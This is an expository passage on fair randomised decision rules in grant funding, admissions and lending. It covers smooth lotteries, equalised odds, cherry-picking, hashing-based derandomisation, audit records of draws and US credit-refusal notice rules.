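The formula gives only each applicant's chance of winning, so the funder also needs a way to draw exactly k winners. In the example, the top applicant always gets one place and the two in the middle compete for the other, so there is a 20% probability that the applicant who scored 0.4 wins and the one who scored 0.7 loses. If each applicant had a separate draw, as in lending, the same chances would produce this inversion only 4% of the time. When places are limited, a place that one applicant loses goes to another, often one with a lower score.

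### How smooth, and at what cost

The guarantee concerns all the applicants' chances together. If reviewers' scores change, then

total change in chances ≤ L × total change in review scores,

where both totals ignore plus and minus signs. L measures how sensitive the lottery is, and a smaller L means a smoother one. If each applicant's score is the average of r reviews, the funder gets this guarantee by setting the slope to w = L × r/2. The 2 is there because the chances always add up to k, so whatever one applicant gains, others lose.

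Smoothness is similar to individual fairness, but it compares applicants' chances with what they would have been under different reviews, rather than comparing two applicants in the same round. Always picking the first k names on a list would be perfectly smooth, because the reviews would have no effect, but it would treat equally good applicants very differently. The Clipped Linear Lottery satisfies both conditions. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if two applicants' chances may differ by at most w times the difference in their scores, no other rule selects a higher total score on average.

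Smoothness has a cost, which Goldberg and colleagues call regret. This is the average loss in total score in the table above. With averages of r reviews, the regret of the Clipped Linear Lottery is never more than

k × (1 − k/n) / (2 × L × r).

In the example with a slope of 2, this bound is 0.125, and the actual loss is 0.06. Halving L makes the lottery twice as smooth and doubles the largest possible loss. They also prove that, unless L is very small, every rule this smooth has a worst-case loss of at least (1 − k/n) times the bound. So if one applicant in ten can win, no equally smooth rule can improve on the bound by more than 10%. If half can win, the proof allows for an equally smooth rule with half the worst-case loss.

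In tests on the three sets of reviews, the Clipped Linear Lottery was much smoother than the Swiss rule or MERIT at the same regret. It also had lower regret than a softmax lottery, which adds random noise to each score and picks the k highest, at every level of smoothness tested. A softmax lottery gives even the weakest applicant some chance, whereas the Clipped Linear Lottery can exclude the weakest applicants and guarantee places to the strongest.

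The funder still has to choose the slope. Goldberg and colleagues consider values of L from 1/r upwards especially natural, but L = 1/r means a slope of one half. An applicant with perfect marks from every reviewer would have a chance at most 50 percentage points higher than one with the lowest possible marks. With a slope of 5 and three reviews on a ten-point scale, one extra point in one review would raise an applicant's chance by at most 19 percentage points, and the draw would apply to average scores within a range 1.8 points wide. Conference scores bunch together, so that range could include a large share of the papers.

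It is also unclear whether a smoother lottery would save panels any time. In a three-tier lottery, panels don't have to argue about small differences within the middle tier, because these don't affect the chance of selection. Each one has a small effect in the Clipped Linear Lottery, so panels may still argue about them. Goldberg and colleagues leave the effect on reviewers to future work.

### Randomising only when quality is unclear

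MERIT, which Goldberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from a range of plausible quality for each applicant, such as the span from their lowest to their highest review score. If two applicants' ranges overlap, either could be better. If one range lies entirely above the other, the applicant with the higher range is clearly better. MERIT uses only this information, not the average scores.

It then looks for the chances that give the best result in the worst case. Suppose there is one place and two applicants with overlapping ranges. If the funder simply picks one, it may be wrong, so in the worst case it selects none of the truly best applicants. If it tosses a coin, it selects the better one half the time, whichever that is. For k places, MERIT chooses the chances pᵢ to maximise

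the smallest possible sum of pᵢ over the true top k,

where "smallest possible" means across all rankings that are consistent with the ranges.

This gives the funder a reason to randomise that the Swiss model does not provide. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder that trusts a full statistical model of its reviews can always do at least as well on average without a draw. MERIT, the Swiss rule and a fixed choice of the top-ranked proposals performed about equally well in their simulations based on the SNSF's model. A funder that accepts the model therefore needs a reason other than better selection to hold a lottery, such as saving time.

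MERIT can also give people in the draw different chances. In one test on NeurIPS reviews, the chances ranged from 16% to 83%, while the Swiss rule gave everyone in its draw 20%. But MERIT does not always give a higher-scoring applicant a better chance. If one applicant's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 0.1 to 0.2, each gets a 50% chance of a single place because the ranges overlap, even though the midpoints are 0.5 and 0.15.

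Under both MERIT and the Swiss rule, an extra place can lower someone's chance of being selected. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to SNSF data from 2020, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. The extra grant moved the funding line, which brought more proposals into the draw. In the Clipped Linear Lottery, an extra place never lowers anyone's chance.

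### When one applicant is clearly better

MERIT never selects an applicant while refusing one who is clearly better. Goldberg and colleagues call this ex post validity, because it applies to every outcome of the draw. MERIT achieves it by shifting probability from the clearly weaker applicant to the stronger one until the weaker has no chance or the stronger is certain of a place. The Swiss rule also has this property. All the ranges in its draw contain the funding line, so they overlap, and nobody in the draw is clearly better than anyone else. A draw among all proposals above a minimum standard can select a proposal while refusing a clearly better one.

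Ex post validity can conflict with smoothness. If the ranges are so narrow that none overlap, every applicant is clearly better or worse than every other, so the funder must select the top k. If a tiny change in one review then swaps the applicants in places k and k + 1, one applicant's chance of selection falls from 100% to 0% and the other's rises from 0% to 100%, which no smooth lottery allows.

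Goldberg and colleagues offer two options. The funder can widen the ranges so that each extends at least 1/(2w) on either side of the applicant's score. With a slope of 2, one applicant is then clearly better only if their scores differ by more than 0.5, and the Clipped Linear Lottery never selects the weaker of two such applicants while refusing the stronger. Or the funder can keep the narrow ranges and use the closest set of chances consistent with them, but it may lose the smoothness guarantee. In the four-applicant example, the first option means that the applicant with 0.7 is not clearly better than the one with 0.4. A funder who thinks the difference is clear has to accept a steeper slope or a jump in the chances.

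### The Dutch medical-school lottery

Dutch medical schools used a lottery that favoured applicants with better school grades. In 1996 there were 1,750 places and about 6,000 applicants. According to Times Higher Education's *Star student challenges lottery* (1996), a computer gave each applicant a random number, and those with low numbers won places. The lottery sorted applicants into categories by exam results, and those in the top category, who scored 8.5 or more out of 10, were three times as likely to get a place as those in the lowest.

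Even the best applicants had at least a 13% chance of refusal under these weights. About 29% of all applicants got in, so the chance of admission in the lowest category was at most 29%, and the best applicants' chance was at most three times that, or 87%.

Meike Vernooy, a 17-year-old with an average of 9.6, drew number 5,175. Erasmus University in Rotterdam had guaranteed her a place whatever the result. The education minister questioned whether the offer was legitimate, and the university later withdrew it when it faced legal action. Ramaker reports in *Selecting university students* that Vernooy lost the lottery three times. A lottery of this size will produce such cases, because even with an 80% chance of winning each time, one applicant in 125 would lose three times in a row.

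Her case combines two faults that the Clipped Linear Lottery can avoid. Applicants in the top category had the same chance whether they scored 8.5 or 9.6, and no score guaranteed a place. After the public debate over her case, the Netherlands introduced new forms of selection, and later rules admitted anyone with an average of 8 or more without a draw. Applicants below 8 could still enter a weighted lottery.

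The Netherlands later abandoned the lottery and required medical schools to select their students. IamExpat's *Dutch universities implement lottery system to increase diversity of medical students* reports that this requirement ended in 2023 and that universities could then use lotteries again. Times Higher Education's *Netherlands plots cautious return to degree admission lotteries* explains that a three-tier lottery was the most popular weighted design in the debate over the new law. But Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that three of the eight medical programmes now ignore grades and give every qualified applicant the same chance. They did so after the education inspectorate criticised selection for creating unequal opportunities.

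### Adding a quota for each group

None of these lotteries equalises error rates between groups, because they treat a given score or range the same way whatever the applicant's group. To change that, the decision maker would have to add a quota for each group and hold separate lotteries.

A quota alone is not enough for equalised odds, because it fixes only the total number of approvals in each group, while equalised odds fixes separate approval rates for repayers and defaulters. In group A of the five-band loan example, the target was to approve 300 of 500 repayers and 100 of 500 defaulters, which takes 400 places. If the lender fills these places with the highest scorers and draws lots within band 4 for the last 150, it approves about 332 repayers and 68 defaulters on average, so it meets the quota but misses the target error rates.

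The lender can reach the target if it chooses the slope as well. If it treats the band numbers 1 to 5 as scores, a Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 0.224 per band gives approval chances of 0%, 18%, 40%, 62% and 85%. On average, this approves 300 repayers and 100 defaulters. Group B would still need its single threshold.

Research funders would find this harder than lenders would, because they would need to know which rejected projects would have succeeded. Wang could trace later citations for about 70% of the rejected papers because their authors could publish them elsewhere, but a project that never gets funding may leave no such record.

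## Ways to avoid deciding at random

A lender can often avoid random decisions by equalising only one of the two error rates between groups, or by accepting a small gap in both, since ordinary score thresholds may then be enough. It can also collect more information about applicants for whom the score predicts poorly, or correct the score where it ranks people in the wrong order. But removing randomness does not always make a rule fairer to individuals. Some non-random rules meet a group criterion by consistently refusing stronger applicants and approving weaker ones.

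### Equalising only one error rate

Under equal opportunity, the lender has to match only the true positive rate. In group A of the five-band example, it can reach group B's rate of 0.60 by approving everyone in band 5 and 60% of band 4. This approves 225 + 75 = 300 of the 500 repayers and 25 + 30 = 55 of the 500 defaulters, so the false positive rate is 0.11.

Some randomness remains because everyone in band 4 has the same score. A more detailed score would let the lender set a threshold inside the band and approve only the applicants above it. Even with the draw, nobody in group A is refused while someone with a lower score gets a loan.

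The lender could also equalise upwards by keeping group A's threshold at band 4, which approves 70% of repayers, and lowering group B's threshold until it approves 70% of repayers there too. More repayers in group B would get loans, but so would more people who default.

Favier and Calders (2024) prove in *Cherry on the Cake* that if the decision maker equalises only one of true positive rates, false positive rates or approval rates, there is always a best rule that never passes over a stronger candidate for a weaker one in the same group. The result holds for any performance measure that never gets worse when both kinds of error become rarer, and it assumes that the decision maker knows each person's true probability of success.

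Equal opportunity leaves false positive rates unequal. In the example, 20% of defaulters in group B get loans, compared with 11% in group A. This difference may be acceptable in lending, where the criterion protects good borrowers from refusal. It is harder to accept in court, where a false positive is a person wrongly labelled high risk. A court could equalise false positive rates instead, but it would then identify a larger share of future reoffenders in some groups than in others.

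### Accepting a small gap

The lender can also keep both requirements but allow a small difference. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, define a relaxed version of equalised odds in which, for any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) ≤ r, for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Here r is the largest gap allowed in either rate, and r = 0 gives exact equalised odds. The next table shows how different gaps would affect group A if the lender did not change group B's threshold. Each row after the first gives the most accurate rule for group A. In the first row, every rule that meets the requirement is equally accurate. Applicants in band 1 never get a loan.

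| Requirement | Band 5 | Band 4 | Band 3 | Band 2 | People facing a draw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds, no gap (fixed randomisation) | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 450 | 70% |
| Equalised odds, gap up to 0.05 | 100% | 71% | 20% | 0% | 310 | 75% |
| Equalised odds, gap up to 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 77.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 175 | 74.5% |

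With a gap of 0.05, band 2 is no longer in the draw and band 4's chance more than doubles. With a gap of 0.10, there is no draw.

However, a gap of 0.10 removes the need for a random draw only because the requirement no longer affects group A. The lender uses the threshold it would have chosen for that group anyway, and good borrowers in group B remain 10 percentage points less likely to get a loan. The lender also loses the incentive to improve its score that, according to Hardt and colleagues, exact equality provides. Someone has to decide how large a gap to allow, and the lender has an interest in a large one.

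According to Cruz and Hardt, people usually apply the method with exact equality because it is simple to compute and popular software lacks an efficient way to allow a gap. Their open-source package, error-parity, provides one using a linear program. *WIP*, a draft code change for Fairlearn, would add the same option there, since Fairlearn's existing tolerance setting doesn't cover equalised odds. Example code in the discussion raises the tolerance from zero in steps of 0.01 so that a user can compare accuracy at each level. The draft still mixes thresholds at random where one threshold per group is not enough, so a small tolerance reduces the randomisation but may not remove it.

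Another option is to train a new model with fairness built in. Cruz and Hardt tested whether this works better than adjusting thresholds, using about 11,000 models and six datasets, five of them from a US census survey. On each dataset, they picked the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, then adjusted its thresholds to meet a series of limits on the gap between groups. At every limit, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other methods they tested, including several that change the training data or the training process.

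"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier studies found retraining better than adjusting thresholds after training because they compared methods that left different gaps between groups or started from models of different quality. To correct for this, the paper resets each fair model's group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, which shows how good the model's underlying scores are. The results cover data in tables, not images or text, and measure only accuracy and gaps between groups. For a lender with ordinary credit records, they suggest that retraining is unlikely to equalise error rates with less loss of accuracy than adjusting thresholds.

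### Learning more about some applicants

If the score predicts less well in one group, the lender can try to find out more about that group. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* proposes this as an alternative to randomisation. One of its objections to random decisions is that they are inefficient because they discard information the decision maker already has.

In the simpler version of the proposal, the decision maker sets an information budget for each group, which is the number of facts it collects about each member. Collecting more facts usually raises a group's ROC curve. The decision maker looks for budgets and thresholds that give the groups the same error rates.

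The other version sets the budget person by person, much as a doctor orders more tests when a diagnosis is unclear. The decision maker

- starts with a few facts and estimates the person's probability of success,
- stops if the estimate is below a lower limit or above an upper one, such as 20% and 80%,
- otherwise collects another fact and estimates again,
- stops anyway when there are no more facts to collect or when they no longer make the estimate much more certain.

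The method can collect facts in the same order for everyone, or it can next collect whichever fact is expected to change the person's estimate most. The model has to work with incomplete records, so the researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When a tree branches on a missing fact, the model follows both branches and averages the results.

They tested both versions on records of 70,305 Mexican households, 1,000 German credit applicants and 906 adults with or without a heart condition. Both versions equalised both error rates without a random draw in all three cases. With the same average number of facts per person, they also made fewer errors than random post-processing over most of the range of possible targets. Budgets for individuals tended to do better than budgets for groups.

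A further test compared group budgets with the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which equalises one error rate for calibrated scores by discarding the scores of randomly chosen people. On the Mexican data and American income data, group budgets achieved the same equality with substantially fewer errors in both groups, again using the same amount of information.

These comparisons assume that information is scarce. Suppose a lender already has complete files on everybody. To equalise error rates by setting information budgets, it might have to ignore part of the files of the better-predicted group, which would still be levelling down, though without a random draw. Someone whose strongest evidence is in the ignored part could be refused while a weaker applicant is approved, and neither would know. The study does not establish how far its methods reduce unfairness within groups.

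Sometimes no budget can equalise both error rates. On the income data, no combination of budgets and thresholds gave the two groups the same pair of rates. For people with few loans or a short credit history, more information may not exist. Where it does, members of the worse-predicted group may have to answer more questions and give up more privacy. In the tests, the researchers treated every fact as equally hard to obtain and did not count these burdens. The method also needs complete records for the people in the training data.

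### Repairing the order of the scores

Thresholds protect stronger applicants only if the score ranks people correctly. A score can be correct on average across the population and still rank members of one group wrongly. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study this problem in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*. In screening, an employer uses a score to decide whom to interview. They call a score within-group monotone if, in every group, the share of qualified people never falls as the score rises.

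Their repair divides the scores into ranges and merges neighbouring ranges until no group's success rate falls from one range to the next higher one. Everyone in a merged range gets that range's average success rate as their new score. The aim is to keep as many separate ranges as possible, because merging discards information.

The choice of ranges to merge matters. The next table uses numbers that fit an example from Okati and colleagues, with two groups of equal size in every range.

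| Score range | Qualified in group 1 | Qualified in group 2 | Qualified overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The overall rate rises with the score, but the middle range has a lower rate than the low range in group 1, and the high range has a lower rate than the middle range in group 2. If the employer first merges the low and middle ranges, group 2 has a rate of 40% in the merged range and 20% in the high range. The employer then has to merge all three ranges, which makes the score useless. If the employer merges the middle and high ranges instead, the rate rises from the low range to the merged range in both groups, from 40% to 50% in group 1 and from 20% to 40% in group 2, and two ranges remain.

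The algorithm finds the best choice by working up the scale. For each possible top range, it stores the most detailed valid way to divide the scores below, then uses these solutions to build the next ones. Because it merges only neighbouring ranges, it may give two people equal scores but never reverses their original order.

Okati and colleagues tested the method on a US census dataset of about 3.2 million people, using employment as a rough stand-in for being qualified. With 15 score ranges, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were in a range that the score placed too low, below one with a smaller share of qualified non-citizens. This almost never happened to people born in the US. The problem became more common with finer scores, affecting less than 5% of the population with 10 ranges or fewer and more than 12% with 40.

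The repair made shortlists only slightly longer when the employer wanted at least five qualified people from a pool of 100. The employer has to interview a few more candidates, so it bears more of the burden of a poor score.

But the repair does not equalise error rates between groups, and Okati and colleagues leave its interaction with group fairness to future work. The most efficient screening rule shortlists everyone above a threshold score and chooses at random among those exactly at it. Merging score ranges can put more people at the threshold, so the repair can also increase the number of people selected or rejected at random.

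A lender that uses equalised odds already takes each applicant's group into account, so it can instead estimate the repayment rate at each score separately for each group and rank people by that estimate. This keeps more detail, but the estimates will be unreliable for small groups. Either repair would help before the lender makes the chance of approval rise with the score. Otherwise, the lender would favour people who are less likely to repay wherever a higher score goes with a lower repayment rate.

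### Fixed rules that prefer weaker applicants

A lender could avoid a random draw and still come close to equalised odds in group A by approving bands 5 and 3 and refusing band 4. It would approve 225 + 60 = 285 of the 500 repayers and 25 + 75 = 100 of the 500 defaulters. The true positive rate would be 0.57, close to group B's 0.60, and the false positive rate would be 0.20, the same as group B's.

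This rule involves no chance, but it is worse for people in band 4 than fixed randomisation is. The lender refuses all 175 of them, although 71% would repay, and lends to all 135 people in band 3, of whom only 44% would repay. That makes 175 × 135 = 23,625 inversions, compared with an average of about 14,900 under fixed randomisation.

In a large population, a fixed rule can nearly always achieve any error rates that a random rule can. Favier and Calders base this on a 1951 theorem by the mathematicians Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, which applies when no single kind of person makes up a measurable share of the population. The fixed rule treats people differently according to details of their records, whether or not those details have anything to do with repayment.

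Favier and Calders say a model cherry-picks if it can approve one person and refuse another in the same group who is more likely to succeed. If each applicant gets a separate draw, fixed randomisation and rising curves both count as cherry-picking. Equalised odds usually forces a lender to cherry-pick, so replacing the draw with a fixed rule does not solve the problem.

### Equalising the success rate of those approved

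Switching to a different criterion can make matters worse. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved people to succeed in every group. Baumann and colleagues prove that the most profitable way to meet this requirement can be to set an upper limit on the score, so that the lender approves the lowest-scoring members of a group and refuses the highest-scoring.

Suppose 45% of approved borrowers in group B repay, and the lender has to match that rate in group A. Even approving everyone in group A gives a repayment rate of 50%, which is too high. The lender can reach 45% by refusing 111 of the 250 people in band 5 and approving everyone else. It would then make 889 loans, of which 400 would be repaid. If a good loan earns 7 and a bad one loses 3, the average profit per loan is still 1.5, so the lender wants to make as many loans as it can, and refusing the best applicants lowers the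 repayment rate to 45% with the fewest refusals.

Baumann and colleagues find the same effect in a simulation with those profits and losses. In the larger group, 39% of people would repay, compared with 60% in the smaller group, which is a tenth of the size. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would approve people in both groups whose probability of repaying is at least 30%. The best rule under predictive parity raises this threshold to 37% in the larger group. In the smaller group, it approves everyone up to 84% and refuses everyone above that. When the groups are the same size, the upper limit disappears, because the lender can raise the threshold to 44% in the group with the lower repayment rate and use an ordinary threshold in the other. Raising it that far would cost the lender too much when the group with the lower repayment rate is ten times as large.

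Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on a stronger requirement, that each label be correct equally often in every group. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule meeting this requirement, if one exists, is unfair to individuals in all but one group. One way to meet it is to give everybody above a threshold the same random chance, which means deciding at random again.

Their results on COMPAS data show another risk. If a court treats releasing a future reoffender as ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend, its best single threshold is to detain anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 15%. Requiring predictive parity changes the threshold to 27% for white defendants and 5% for others, so the court detains nearly all non-white defendants. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) questions whether fairness constraints are appropriate, citing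 cases in which they make some subgroups much worse off.

Favier and Calders illustrate a broader warning with a college that must have the same graduation rate among the men and women it admits. Suppose 80% of the men and 88 of the 100 women it admits would graduate. The college could equalise the rates by admitting 40 more women who each have a 60% chance of graduating, which gives an expected 112 graduates out of 140, or 80%. It could also do so by admitting 10 more women who are certain to drop out, which gives 88 out of 110, also 80%. A college that wants to admit as few extra students as possible would choose the second option, although none of the additional women would benefit.

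They prove that this can happen with any fairness measure that improves whenever a model gets more people right in one category and no fewer in the other, as the graduation rate of those admitted does. The only exception is a measure that gives every efficient rule the same value. For any other such measure, every optimal rule cherry-picks under some combination of groups and performance measure. They expect this to be fairly common in practice, because it can arise when predictions are worse for a small group than for a large one, but the proof does not show how often it happens.

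They advise building the most reliable score possible and then making any adjustment for fairness in a separate, visible step. If a lender trains fairness into the score, the model may rank weaker applicants above stronger ones. Decisions based on thresholds would then appear to favour stronger applicants, and an audit using the same scores would miss the problem.

### Almost no randomness, with several possible outcomes

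Some decisions have more than two outcomes, such as assigning a student to one of several courses. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the most accurate rule for such decisions under a limit on the gap between groups. The rule adjusts the probability of each outcome to reduce the gap, then picks the outcome with the highest adjusted score. It needs a random draw only when two or more outcomes tie for the highest score.

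To make the rule easier to compute, they let the choice vary smoothly with the adjusted scores βᵢ:

chance of outcome i = exp(βᵢ/τ) / [exp(β₁/τ) + … + exp(βₘ/τ)].

The parameter τ controls how random the rule is. If two outcomes have adjusted scores of 0.55 and 0.50, the first has a 62% chance of being chosen when τ is 0.1 and more than 99% when τ is 0.01. In practice τ is small, so they describe the rule as "already nearly deterministic". A user can remove the remaining randomness by always taking the top outcome, but this may reduce accuracy somewhat or make the gap slightly larger than the limit allows.

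Ties are rare partly because these rules decide without using a person's actual group. They use the person's other details to estimate how likely the person is to belong to each group, and the adjustment depends on that estimate. Two people in the same group with equal prospects can therefore get different decisions because one's record is more typical of the group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may not address individual fairness.

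Ties matter much more if the lender uses group membership and requires equalised odds. Group A's target lies below its ROC curve, so at the target approval and refusal must tie for everyone in the group, whatever their score. If the adjusted scores favoured approval for some people in group A and refusal for others, the best rule would be a threshold, which would put the group on its curve. Because everyone is tied, the formula for the most accurate rule does not determine whom to approve, and the lender still has to choose between a draw and some other way of dividing people whose scores differ.

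## Making the draw and explaining a refusal

A lender that gives an applicant a one-third chance of a loan must choose how to make the draw. It can draw separately for each person, draw once for a whole group, or calculate a random-looking number from the applicant's details. Each person's chance is the same under all three methods, but the methods differ in how many inversions they produce, how close each batch comes to the target error rates, and what happens when people apply again. They also affect what the lender can truthfully tell the people it refuses.

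### One draw or many

In group A of the five-band example, 450 people are in the random band, each with a one-third chance of a loan. If the lender makes a separate draw for each applicant, it approves 150 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The true and false positive rates stay close to their targets of 0.60 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The lender accepts an average of 14,900 inversions in return.

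If the lender instead draws one threshold for the whole group, nobody is refused while a group member with a lower score is accepted. But the results for the whole batch then depend on a single draw.

| Threshold drawn | Probability | False positive rate | True positive rate | Loans | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 5 | 2/3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 250 | 25 |
| Band 2 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 700 | 250 |
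| Average | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 400 | 100 |

The rates meet the target on average, but not in any single batch. Group B has one fixed threshold, so its rates stay at 0.20 and 0.60, and in any batch both rates differ between the groups by either 15 or 30 percentage points. If the lender had left group A's threshold at band 4, the gaps would have been 5 and 10 points. An auditor who examines one batch would find more inequality than if the lender had made no correction.

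No way of drawing can meet the target without inversions. If a batch contains no inversions, the lender has approved people from the top of the score range downwards. To approve 300 repayers in group A this way, it would have to stop somewhere in band 4, by which point it would have approved at most 75 defaulters, short of the target of 100.

The lender could compromise by drawing a new threshold every week. There would be no inversions among people who apply in the same week, and over 52 similar weeks the average true positive rate would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. But someone in band 4 who applied in a strict week would still be refused while someone in band 2 who applied in a lenient week was approved. Over the year, inversions would be almost as common as with separate draws.

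### Applying again

If the lender makes a fresh draw for every application, persistence pays. An applicant with a one-third chance who applies up to three times gets a loan with probability

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

If everyone in the random band tried again after losing the draw, group A's true positive rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.77 and its false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.37, so its error rates would no longer match group B's. If only some people tried again, the advantage would go to those who know about the draw and have time for another attempt. Where few people lose the draw, a second attempt almost cancels its effect. Under the fixed rule for black applicants in the 2003 credit data, 2.8% of people in the band lose the first draw, but fewer than 0.1% would lose two in a row.

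*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) illustrates the problem with a spam filter that stops a message 99% of the time. If the filter makes a new draw for each copy, a spammer who sends 200 copies has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

A lender can prevent people from getting a new draw by reapplying if it stores each person's first result and reuses it for a set period. It can also tie the draw to the person, so that a second application gives the same result without anyone looking up the first.

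### Replacing the draw with a hash

A hash function turns data into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same data. Cotter and colleagues use one in place of the draw. The lender picks a hash function h at random, once, from a family of functions that turn each applicant's record into a whole number from 1 to k. It then approves applicant x if

p(x) ≥ (2h(x) − 1) / (2k),

where p(x) is the applicant's chance of approval. Suppose k is 1,000 and the chance is 1/3. An applicant whose number is 250 gets a loan, because 499/2,000 is about 0.25. One whose number is 700 does not, because 1,399/2,000 is about 0.70. In all, 333 of the 1,000 possible numbers lead to approval.

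The functions must be pairwise independent, meaning that one person's number gives no information about any other person's. Cotter and colleagues prove that the group's error rates are then likely to stay close to those of the random rule, as long as no large share of people have the same record. For group A, if everyone's record is different and k is large, their formula gives at least a 95% probability that both rates are within 9 percentage points of the target. The bound is cautious, since the standard deviation is still only about 1.4 points.

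The usual, simpler way to remove randomness is to approve everyone whose chance of approval is above 50% and refuse everyone else. In group A, this would mean refusing everyone in the random band. Cotter and colleagues compared this cutoff with hashing on several datasets, measuring how much each changed the gap in true positive rates between a protected group and the whole population. On test data about law students, the cutoff changed the gap by up to 0.11 and hashing by up to 0.03. But on COMPAS data, the cutoff caused almost no change, while hashing again changed the gap by up to 0.03.

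The lender also has to decide what to hash. If it hashes the whole application, an applicant can get a new draw by changing a minor detail. If it hashes a permanent identifier, such as a social security number, applying again gives the same draw. But someone with an unlucky number would then lose every draw that used the same function, possibly at several lenders. Hashing the identifier together with the lender's name and the year would give each person a different number at each lender and a new one every year.

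Hashing the score alone would be worse because everyone in a band would get the same number. With probability 2/9, the lender would approve all 140 people in band 2 while refusing all 175 in band 4.

### Keeping similar people together

Hashing gives the same person the same answer, but it can give two nearly identical people different answers. Two people in group A's random band get different answers with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%, the same as with separate draws. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that hashing can be almost as bad for individual fairness as tossing a coin for everyone. They construct cases in which the original rule gives similar people almost equal chances, but after hashing, every pair has a nearly 50% chance of getting different answers.

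Cotter and colleagues suggest putting similar people into clusters and giving each cluster one number. The lender then has to define similarity and be able to justify treating people on either side of a cluster boundary differently. Using fewer clusters keeps more similar people together but makes the group's error rates less predictable.

They also propose a method for rules that choose among a few fixed classifiers, such as the two thresholds in fixed randomisation. The lender orders the people in each cluster by some score and picks a random starting point. It then assigns about a third of them to the lenient threshold and the rest to the strict one. In their experiments, this method performed as well as hashing and was more likely to treat similar people alike.

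Wu and colleagues make the boundaries between clusters random, using a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. It has two steps:

- One function sorts people into buckets, so that the probability of two people landing in different buckets equals the distance between them, d(x, y), on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A second function gives each bucket a random number, and the lender approves everyone in the bucket whose chance is at least that high.

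For example, if distance depends only on scores, the lender could cut the score scale into ranges 20 points wide, starting at a random place. Two people whose scores are one point apart would have a 5% chance of falling into different ranges.

The guarantee depends on how smooth the original rule is. Suppose the chances of approval for two people differ by at most α × d(x, y) + β, and let p(x) be the lower of the two chances. The probability that the two people get different answers is then at most

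[α + 2p(x)(1 − p(y))] × d(x, y) + β + ε,

where ε is a rounding error that shrinks as k grows. The additional term, 2p(x)(1 − p(y)), is never more than 1/2. In an example with α = 1, β = 0 and k = 500, Wu and colleagues calculate that there is at least a 75% probability of drawing functions that give the same answer to at least 76% of pairs no more than 0.05 apart. If the chance of approval jumps at a threshold, hashing does not remove the jump.

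In exchange, the number of people the lender approves becomes less predictable, because a whole bucket wins or loses together. Wu and colleagues show that the variance of the approval rate is at most

(average share of people in the largest bucket) × (average of p(1 − p)) + 1/k.

The next table compares the methods for group A. It assumes two people in the random band at a distance of 0.1, and 20 buckets with equal numbers of people from the band.

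| Method | Probability that the two get different answers | Standard deviation of the number approved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 44% | 10 |
| Hashing each person | 44% | 10 |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 4% | 47 |
| One shared threshold | 0% | 212 |

Wu and colleagues prove that no method preserves individual fairness better than a shared random threshold, but its results vary more than those of the other methods compared. Locality-sensitive hashing falls between the extremes on both fairness and variability.

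However, the method does not help the loan applicant with a score of 49.5. With ranges 20 points wide, that applicant and the one with 25 always fall into different ranges, so their numbers are independent. The probability that only the lower-scored applicant gets a loan is still 25%. The method only protects people from losing to others with similar scores. Wu and colleagues also leave guarantees for protected groups to future work.

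### Records that let someone check the draw

An applicant cannot tell from a refusal whether the lender made the draw honestly. If an employee can secretly repeat a one-third draw ten times, a favoured applicant has a 98% chance of getting through. To let an auditor reproduce each decision, the lender should record

- the rule, including the version of the scoring model and each group's thresholds and probabilities,
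- the applicant's score and group, and the resulting chance of approval,
- the seed (the starting value for the random number generator) or the hash function, along with the number it produced for the applicant,
- the times when the lender fixed the seed, received the application and made the draw.

The times matter because a lender that chooses the seed after seeing the applications can try several and keep the one whose results it prefers. It can rule this out by giving the seed to an auditor before it sees them.

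By default, Fairlearn's threshold tool draws new random numbers at each call, so repeating a call can change the answers. Setting its random_state option to a whole number makes the results reproducible, but also restarts the same sequence at every call. A lender that processed applicants one at a time with the same seed would compare all of them with the same random number, and so would be making one shared draw, perhaps without realising it.

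### What a US lender has to tell an applicant

In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a consumer lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A refusal notice must give specific reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and citing the lender's internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

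The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons given for refusing credit to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

Telling a refused applicant "You lost a draw" would probably not be enough on its own. Drawing lots is one of the lender's policies, and the sentence does not explain why the applicant was in the draw instead of being certain of a loan. But leaving out the draw would be misleading, because other people with the same score got loans. A lender might respond that when a refusal is based on a scoring system, the commentary limits the reasons to the factors actually scored, which do not include a random number.

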